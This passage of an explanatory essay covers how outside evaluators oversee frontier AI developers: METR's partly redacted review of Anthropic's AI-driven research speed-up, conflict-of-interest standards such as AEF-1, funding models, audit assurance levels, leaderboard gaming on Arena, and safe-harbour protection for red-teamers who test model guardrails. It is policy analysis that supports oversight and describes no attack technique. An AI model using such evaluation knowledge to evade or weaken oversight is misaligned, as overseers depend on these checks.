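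The benchmark evidence for the first conclusion came from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about a report Anthropic had released in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic added that the speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of 2 overall. Brinsa (2026),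 in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish that comparison, although it could have redacted it because it came from a private document. The comparison shows the value of access to unredacted text, since an outsider with only the public version would have had no reason to suspect that the private wording was less definite.

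### What a reader can check in the 1.9 estimate

Anyone with an account can run public tests on Anthropic's released models and see whether the older scores look right. But the estimate depends heavily on models that nobody outside the company can test. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change of pace. Only the scores of the newer internal models make that explanation hard to believe. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these internal models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

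METR did not test those models either. According to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received access to them, and worked from records and interviews. Readers therefore have to trust Anthropic's measurements for the most important points on the chart, as well as METR's judgement that those measurements were sound.

METR also published several alternative estimates, so readers can judge how much the result depends on its choices. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because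 Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

An informed reader might therefore accept that progress had sped up but doubt that it had doubled. METR replies that it also relied on evidence other than benchmarks. Some of that evidence is public but weak. For example, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence.

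The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but other explanations remain. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. To test that idea, an economist would compare when new researchers joined with when the largest improvements occurred, and see whether the improvements followed the hiring or the use of AI tools. METR had data on headcount and on which staff had contributed to progress. Without the details, the economist can learn that METR considered other causes and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but she can't repeat the comparison or find a mistake in it.

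A redaction right can prevent anyone from testing a conclusion even if it leaves the conclusion intact. Anthropic did not alter METR's estimate of "around twice", so a reader who trusts METR has learned something important. But a reader who suspects an error or thinks METR was too cautious cannot check the estimate. Because METR has the right to disclose redactions, such a reader can learn which conclusions depend on missing material, but nothing more.

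Trust is a bigger problem because specialists who saw the evidence interpreted it differently. METR's team disagreed among themselves, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so an outside specialist who saw the same information might reach yet another view. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of those bottlenecks.

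METR acknowledged that the report does not achieve transparency about evidence, because the public cannot judge the material, reconcile it with other sources and reach its own conclusions. It wrote that people had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for such transparency in general in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods for measuring the danger, and that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. An accountant's verdict can be short because other accountants know the tests behind it, but METR had no established tests to refer to.

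### Anthropic's reasons for the redactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its responsible scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement, in which he wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He also stressed that METR had formed its conclusions with complete independence and that he agreed with many of them.

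The roadmap argument is serious. If one training method had produced much of the gain, describing it in the report could have helped every competitor within weeks and sped up what METR was warning about. The argument is weaker for figures that show the size of a gain but not how Anthropic achieved it. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions covered such figures.

They also can't tell a safety motive from a commercial one, since either would lead Anthropic to cut the same pages. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The headline finding hardly threatened the sale, because rapid progress may attract investors even as it alarms safety researchers. A sceptic might worry that the missing evidence would have made the acceleration look smaller. METR was best placed to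 say whether the cuts were reasonable, and it had given such a verdict in October 2025. This time, Brinsa observes, it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

Neither of McCandlish's reasons is a strong objection to showing the full report in confidence to someone who does not build AI. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, urged the US Congress to subpoena the company. In November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked for the unredacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, repeated that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and conceded that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

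Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter under the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that this did not rule out giving it confidentially to a committee of Parliament. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A committee could leak the material, and its members might need expert help to interpret the data. But it would be a second reader that neither works for Anthropic nor depends on the company for future access.

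METR's embedded team at Anthropic, which is separate from the eleven-week assessment, works under the narrower redaction terms announced in October. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators and is reserving such terms for the upper two. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

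## The AEF-1 standard and conflicts of interest among evaluators

METR negotiated its terms one project at a time. Evaluators have also tried to agree on common minimum terms, mainly through the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum is a network of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. On 4 December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a 19-page standard with a checklist covering the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest.

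Adopting AEF-1 is voluntary, and the standard applies to evaluators, so it cannot require developers to grant anything. When OpenAI gave SecureBio too little time, SecureBio could only test less and disclose the lack of time.

### What AEF-1 forbids and what evaluators only have to disclose

SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has explained how it meets each part. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It tells readers when its access was too limited to judge something. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the wording. Its reports list the tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, and how long it had the model. SecureBio also makes some redactions itself to avoid publishing dangerous biological details.

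AEF-1's strictest rule on ties between evaluators and developers is that an evaluator must be able to state that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control" over it. Halden, the invented developer from earlier, could not set up Fenwick as a subsidiary and call the results independent.

Lesser ties only have to be disclosed. The evaluator must report shareholdings and answer whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor. If one of Fenwick's testers works for Halden two days a week, Fenwick answers "yes", and the evaluation can go ahead with her on the team. This is partly justified, because a developer that controls an evaluator could have shaped any part of the report, whereas readers can at least try to allow for one compromised tester if they know what she worked on and how much her judgement mattered.

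### The open letter and its limits on redaction

An evaluator working inside a developer depends on its host even more than one testing a model through an ordinary account. After Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter of 18 September, and the number later passed 200. They asked all frontier developers (those building the most advanced models) to accept at least five conditions:

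- Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Frontier developers do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and encourages them to report where they disagree with one another or with its own staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, along with the terms of their access. They can also speak to the developer's board promptly and without a filter.
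- Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators get reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on even after a harsh report.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties is exempt.

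The signatories were most specific about redaction, which they would allow only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. The redaction process would also have a time limit, so a developer could not hold up a report indefinitely by continuing to review it. The signatories did not propose a number of days. The limit would apply only to the process, so a passage removed on proper grounds could stay secret permanently.

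These terms would have ruled out several clauses in the agreements that evaluators signed. OpenAI can ask Transluce to cut any non-public information, and Anthropic could cut any such information from the assessment that METR published in November. Both grounds are much wider than the five interests in the letter. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would also be hard to justify, since it covers every result, including those that reveal no secret.

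Anthropic might still have kept many of its redactions. It cited commercial sensitivity and the danger of helping other developers speed up, which fit reasonably well under intellectual property and public safety. The outcome would depend largely on who decides whether an interest is "critical". The signatories named no arbiter, so the decision would probably fall to the developer.

Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that fell short of the letter on access and redaction, though it secured direct contact with the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also signed, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive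 they must be.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Two blog posts by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman contain the most detailed criticism of the Forum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced money and careers among the Forum's members, AI companies and charities. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He applied a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every detail of a conflict. He suggests that few people would hesitate to answer yes if the companies were BP and Shell.

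Some people involved in the project responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which is the only reply he reports. He answered on 3 December. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) criticises the standard clause by clause, beginning with an invented case. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, and their father invests in it. The man gives his sister his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that he would lose the job and any future invitation if he wrote a harsh report, so he writes a favourable one and accepts the offer. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

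The gap is clearest for employment. The AEF-1 question is whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so someone who left such a job last month, or has an offer for one, can honestly answer "no". AEF-1 sets no period of past employment that a disclosure must cover, whereas the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic this autumn was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to its report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of GPT-4o's behaviour on mental health. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist omits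 his recent employment. A four-year rule would have covered both Hewitt and Cunningham.

Bak-Coleman is right about the wording of the question, but AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job negotiation with the company under assessment surely qualifies. METR seems to have read the duty that way, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's report. But the general duty helps only when an evaluator thinks to apply it, and Cunningham's case suggests that evaluators miss things the checklist does not cover. Adding a question about the past four years and any current job talks would take almost no effort.

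A second gap in AEF-1 is that it bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals, so OpenAI could in principle control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held in it. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, no public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The open letter's signatories go further than AEF-1 and object to any frontier developer owning or governing an evaluator, but they did not say whether a minority stake counts as ownership.

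The general duty again covers more than the checklist when it comes to family and friends. A sister's shares are a potential conflict even if no question mentions sisters. METR has disclosed that some people on one project had "close personal relationships with AI company staff", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those staff. Readers can learn from such a broad disclosure that ties exist, but not how close they are or whether anyone with such a tie made an important decision.

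Donors' investments are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets the people who fund evaluators hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR says it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, but as worded, that rule does not cover an outside investor who has never worked for one. Bak-Coleman anticipates the response that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and he replies that the structure damages public trust whatever the individuals intend.

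He does not show that a donor has ever changed a finding. For that to happen, a donor would have to care about the result, and the evaluator would have to know that and give way. Still, an evaluator could at least ask its largest donors about their holdings and publish the answers. This would be much harder for money that arrives through a pooled fund.

No standard for evaluators could resolve his remaining complaint, about dependence on future access, because the developer decides whom to invite back. That concern had already influenced METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face incident. The letter's protection from retaliation might help, but a developer can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason.

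### Recusal and the supply of evaluators

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a conflict-of-interest rule for their treatment guideline panels that is stricter than disclosure but less strict than exclusion. Many of the best-informed cardiologists have ties to drug or device companies. As Bak-Coleman describes the policy, a panel member with a relevant tie can discuss a recommendation but cannot vote on it. Ties to a company that makes a competing product also count, so the rule covers rivals in a way that AEF-1's ban on control does not.

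The rule does not fit AI evaluation well, because evaluators often have nothing to vote on. Suppose Fenwick's specialist in network break-ins is discussing a job with Halden, and Halden objects that two of the three practice networks its model took over had an unrealistic flaw. Under a rule like the cardiologists', she could explain how common such flaws are, and her colleagues would decide whether to count those networks. But she may also have built the networks and chosen how long the model could keep trying. Those choices affect the result as much as any vote, so the rule would have to apply from the design of the test onwards to be effective.

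Evaluators have set their own rules, which differ. Apollo Research removes from an evaluation anyone considered to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). METR decides case by case and says its policy balances "required skills and potential bias". Apollo's rule is easier for an outsider to check, though it doesn't specify whether a job offer counts as a financial interest. METR can keep a specialist it can't replace, but readers have to trust that it balanced skills and bias well.

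Excluding everyone who had ever worked for a developer would make qualified evaluators harder to find. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on both nuclear safety and British government AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said that METR needs staff who might otherwise work for developers, because developers' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of training. Demand for evaluators may also grow, because California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

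Narrower exclusions would hinder evaluations much less. METR lists 25 technical staff, and its eleven-week assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half of them. METR could probably have replaced one person who was discussing a job with the company, or at least kept that person from working on the conclusions. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluations, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate models. Many of them would need training and access first, but the pool of possible evaluators is larger than the few organisations that developers now invite.

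### Who pays for evaluations

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". METR takes no money from AI companies, so it does not have to fear losing a paying customer over a harsh report. It is funded mainly by donations, and its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. But METR still uses free computing from the companies, including for its own research and engineering, and its donors have to fund salaries that compete with the developers'.

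Apollo Research argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and generally charges clients the market rate. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and any separate grant or investment from an organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs on projects and takes no payment for others. Fees let an evaluator grow with demand instead of waiting for a donor. But an evaluator that earns most of its income from three or four developers has reason to keep each of them happy, even if no payment depends on a result.

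A pooled fund could prevent any single developer from cutting off an evaluator's income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because donations are too small and unpredictable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the developers founded, would provide the first money. The developers as a group could still withhold money from an evaluator they all disliked, unless somebody else decided who received grants. Each developer would also still control access to its own models.

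### The charge of closeness to effective altruism

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Part of the movement treats catastrophe from advanced AI as a leading priority. METR acknowledges support from Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both important funders in the movement. Bak-Coleman also points to Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight AI Standards and previously worked for OpenAI and Longview.

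The effect of these ties on a report is less obvious. An evaluator who entered the field fearing catastrophe might exaggerate danger, whereas Bak-Coleman's worry about investors suggests that evaluators would be too lenient. METR's record does not fit the suspicion of exaggeration well. METR judged the catastrophic risk from GPT-5 to be low, and it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though it criticised the company's reasoning. It also receives funding from foundations and government bodies outside the movement.

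Bias in the choice of subjects is more plausible. Donors who fear the loss of human control will fund tests for that risk, and fewer people may study discrimination or harm to vulnerable users. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people. Transluce's work on mental health is a single counterexample from within the Forum.

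In its letter, the Forum demands that developers embed several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements, which would be a partial remedy. The signatories include Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, neither of whom is associated with effective altruism. Their support shows that the conditions appeal beyond the movement, but it does not make the organisations that developers have invited so far any more varied.

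### Auditing and assurance levels

Disclosed ties help readers judge the evaluator, but readers also need to know how much the evaluator could see. Brundage and colleagues tried to make that visible in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. They want auditors to have deep and secure access to non-public information, so that they can verify developers' safety and security claims and judge developers' systems and practices against set standards. They argue that full publication could not replace such audits, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, the paper sets out eight principles for these audits, including independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring.

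Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit can support. They range from AAL-1, an audit of a system within a fixed period, to AAL-4, continuous verification meant to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. According to a summary by the security firm RockCyber, the paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

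Such a label would make it harder for a developer to present a brief test as a thorough examination. It would also give the developer a reason to grant more access if customers or regulators came to expect a higher level. But the levels would not protect against a biased auditor, who could have months of access and still go easy on a future employer. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would not make up for poor access either, because even an evaluator with no ties to the industry cannot verify a developer's internal safeguards from an ordinary customer account.

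## Public benchmarks and uninvited testing

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. A benchmark organisation can run most of them with an ordinary customer account, so it needs less from developers than an embedded assessor does. But developers also fund benchmarks, enter unreleased models in them and sit on the committees that run them, and each role can give a developer some control over what the public learns.

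### OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that dozens of mathematicians had helped to write. OpenAI had paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50.

Epoch AI can test any model on the problems and publish the result without OpenAI's approval, even if a rival's model does better than OpenAI's. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. If Fenwick, the invented evaluator from earlier, suspected that some of the official answers were wrong, it could not check them unless OpenAI agreed.

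The contract also let OpenAI delay the disclosure of its own involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. OpenAI said then that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems in OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI now named its sponsor, but did not explain until early 2025 that OpenAI also owned the problems and had access to them. Epoch AI does not blame the contract for that second omission.

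Many of the mathematicians had not known who was sponsoring their work. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, but Epoch AI did not do so systematically. Mathematicians who were not told had no chance to refuse if they objected to helping a developer.

OpenAI's access gives it an advantage even if it keeps its verbal promise not to train on the problems. It can test successive checkpoints in private and announce a score when it likes the result. Rivals have to wait for Epoch AI to test their models.

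To guard against this, Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems and compare a model's score on those with its score on the rest. The comparison would expose a large unfair advantage but could easily miss a moderate one. A model that can really solve a quarter of such problems would usually score between 13 and 37 percent on a set of 50, with the variation due to chance.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information without being asked. Its results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. These changes address secrecy but do not change who owns the original problems.

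### Private testing on Arena

Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena turns the results into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of rating players from their wins and losses. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, its chance of winning a vote is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time.

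Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 contests in early 2025 to trace unreleased models that developers were testing under false names, which they identified partly from the models' answers about their own identity. They found 27 from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic labs.

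Arena did not require Meta to publish the scores of all 27 variants. Meta could look at the results, release the variant it liked best and not disclose the others, much as drug companies could once publish only their successful trials. Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Instead, they had to estimate how much developers gain in general from choosing among variants this way.

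### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose Halden, the invented developer, enters five identical copies of a model under different names. The model's true score is 1200, and each copy receives 1,000 votes, Arena's usual minimum. Against equally good opponents, each copy's win rate then has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 11 points on Arena's scale.

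The five copies might then score 1185, 1194, 1201, 1207 and 1213. Their average is 1200, but Halden releases the highest-scoring copy and advertises 1213. Suppose a rival has a slightly better model, with a true score of 1208. If the rival enters it only once, it will typically rank below Halden's.

Each additional copy raises the expected best result, but by less than the one before. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 11 points, the best result from two copies will be 6 points too high on average, the best of five 13 points, the best of ten 17, and the best of 27 about 22.

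Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of one of their own models without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other companies or labs ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer that publishes only its higher score benefits from that noise.

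Arena had a better case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had also run a simulation, but they reported inconsistent gains from it, about 100 points from ten variants in their summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. Arena pointed out that such gains depend on how much the researchers assume the variants differ, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method used for Halden's copies gives about 14 points in that case, so Arena's figure is plausible for variants whose scores differ only by luck.

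Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the best one improves the released model, at least in pleasing Arena's voters. Arena considers this a benefit of private testing. It also argues that the part of a score due to luck soon disappears. New votes on Halden's released copy will average 1200 rather than 1213, so adding 2,000 of them to the original 1,000 would cut the excess from 13 points to about 4. But Halden may already have advertised its rank during launch week.

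The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated privilege of a few large developers, while Arena says it published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer can use it. Several of the researchers, including the two lead authors, disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues reply that Cohere had never tested privately before their study and did so only for their experiments.

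### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on the number of private variants, such as three at a time. Arena has done neither. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test several variants "subject to our system's constraints", and the version in force in October has the same rule.

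Arena did adopt some smaller changes. It now keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though Arena had officially retired only 47 of them. Arena also logs changes to its methods. A developer that wants a score at launch for a model available early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public. Arena marks pre-release scores as preliminary until it has "enough" new votes, but it no longer says how many that is.

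A developer's power over an evaluation now depends mainly on whether it has released the model. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena will not pause or stop a test of a public model once the test has begun, and will publish the score. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, and Arena gives the results only to the developer. This gives the developer a veto over publication, similar to OpenAI's ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models.

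Developers would probably test fewer early models if Arena published every failure. Arena could instead publish how many variants each developer tried before a release. Readers could then allow for the developer having picked its best-scoring variant, and no developer would have to reveal which ideas had failed.

### How MLCommons lets competitors judge each other

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Rival companies submit their own results and then review one another's. MLCommons (2026) reported 24 submitters in June 2026, including AMD, Google and NVIDIA.

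Under its review rules as of May 2024, MLCommons relies on a "balance of interests" instead of avoiding conflicts of interest. Submitters can stay in the room while the committee discusses their results. Every company can vote on every question, including objections to its own submission, because its competitors vote too.

The process takes about four weeks. On the day of the deadline, all submitters receive a summary of everyone's results, and they can inspect all the code. Each must review at least one other submission. Companies have a week to object, and an objection must cite the lines of code at fault and the rule they break. The accused company replies the following Monday. It can accept the objection and fix the problem, or leave the decision to the committee.

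Under the rules, the committee first seeks "grudging consensus". If that fails, each submitting organisation gets one vote and a simple majority decides. The chairs vote only to break a tie, and if none of them is able and willing to do so, a random number generator breaks it. If the committee upholds an objection and then rejects the company's fix, it can ask the company to withdraw the result or move it to a division with looser rules. Excluding a submission as deceptive takes two-thirds of the submitters, which would be 16 votes out of 24.

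A single company therefore cannot block a rival's result or save its own with one vote. This works as long as the voters want different things. Companies that build their systems around the same supplier's chips might vote together, and committee members have little reason to object to a shortcut they all use.

Submitters can also withdraw some or all of their results until the Wednesday of the third week, 19 days after they first see their competitors' results. The committee's discussions are confidential, and the rules do not provide for a public notice of withdrawal. A company that finishes last can withdraw without the public knowing, although, unlike on Arena, its competitors will know, so the published ranking may leave out some of the slowest systems.

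Once results are public, any member of MLCommons can still object to a fault in them if correcting it would lower performance by more than 5 percent. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the complaint. If they take it up, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, which makes the rule at this stage closer to recusal. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* links to a public log of results that the consortium has changed or invalidated.

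Outsiders can run the benchmarks too, but MLCommons restricts what they publish. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require them to label their results "unverified" and to wait to publish them until two weeks after the official publication for that version of the benchmark. Nobody may compare an MLPerf result with a result from a different benchmark. Violators have three business days to take the material down, and MLCommons can bar them from future rounds. Because the two-week wait has a fixed end, it is a much milder right to delay than an open-ended review.

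Developers would find it hard to copy this system for tests of dangerous abilities. It depends on companies showing their code to rivals, and OpenAI withholds some material even from assessors who have signed confidentiality agreements.

### Testing without an invitation

A researcher who tests a public model on her own initiative has no contract to negotiate, but she accepts the developer's terms of service when she opens an account. In March 2024, 23 researchers examined seven developers' policies in the paper behind the safe harbour proposal that AI as Normal Technology presented. They found that the terms for leading systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much ordinary safety research. For example, a researcher could break the terms by getting past a model's guardrails.

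A ban of this kind can stop a test even if the developer never sues, because the developer can close the researcher's account, which she may need for all her other work. The 23 researchers knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge whether each suspension was reasonable.

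"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of its 23 authors. Southen and Gary Marcus found that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted material. According to the paper, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification. He had to pay for each new account, and Midjourney blocked credit cards and email addresses that he might have used to return.

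Lawsuits are a less common but more frightening danger. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how far these laws apply to a cleverly worded question. But when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

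Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the model) are easier to test because researchers can run them on their own computers and have no account to lose. This is one reason so much early testing focused on Meta's Llama models. But the Llama 2 licence still ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

### The 2024 call for a safe harbour

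The researchers asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Those rules could include a delay, usually 90 days, between reporting a flaw and publishing it. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal and reinstate anyone it had suspended by mistake. It would also not restrict research merely for being against its interests.

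The proposal protects only people who can show afterwards that they obeyed the rules, so it would not shield a criminal who claimed to be a researcher and used a model to cause harm. Deciding whether to suspend an account is harder, because the developer has to do it before knowing what the user intends. A careful tester of biological dangers and a would-be poisoner may ask very similar questions. The researchers suggested that universities or non-profits could vet testers in advance and take responsibility for them.

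"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" argued that the developer should not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that judgement for themselves in their existing protections for security research, so either could withdraw the protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). OpenAI had already responded to a draft by extending its legal protection to "academic model safety research", although it was unclear what that phrase covered. Even so, Stanford HAI reported in February 2025 that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection.

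### Protection for uninvited testers by late 2026

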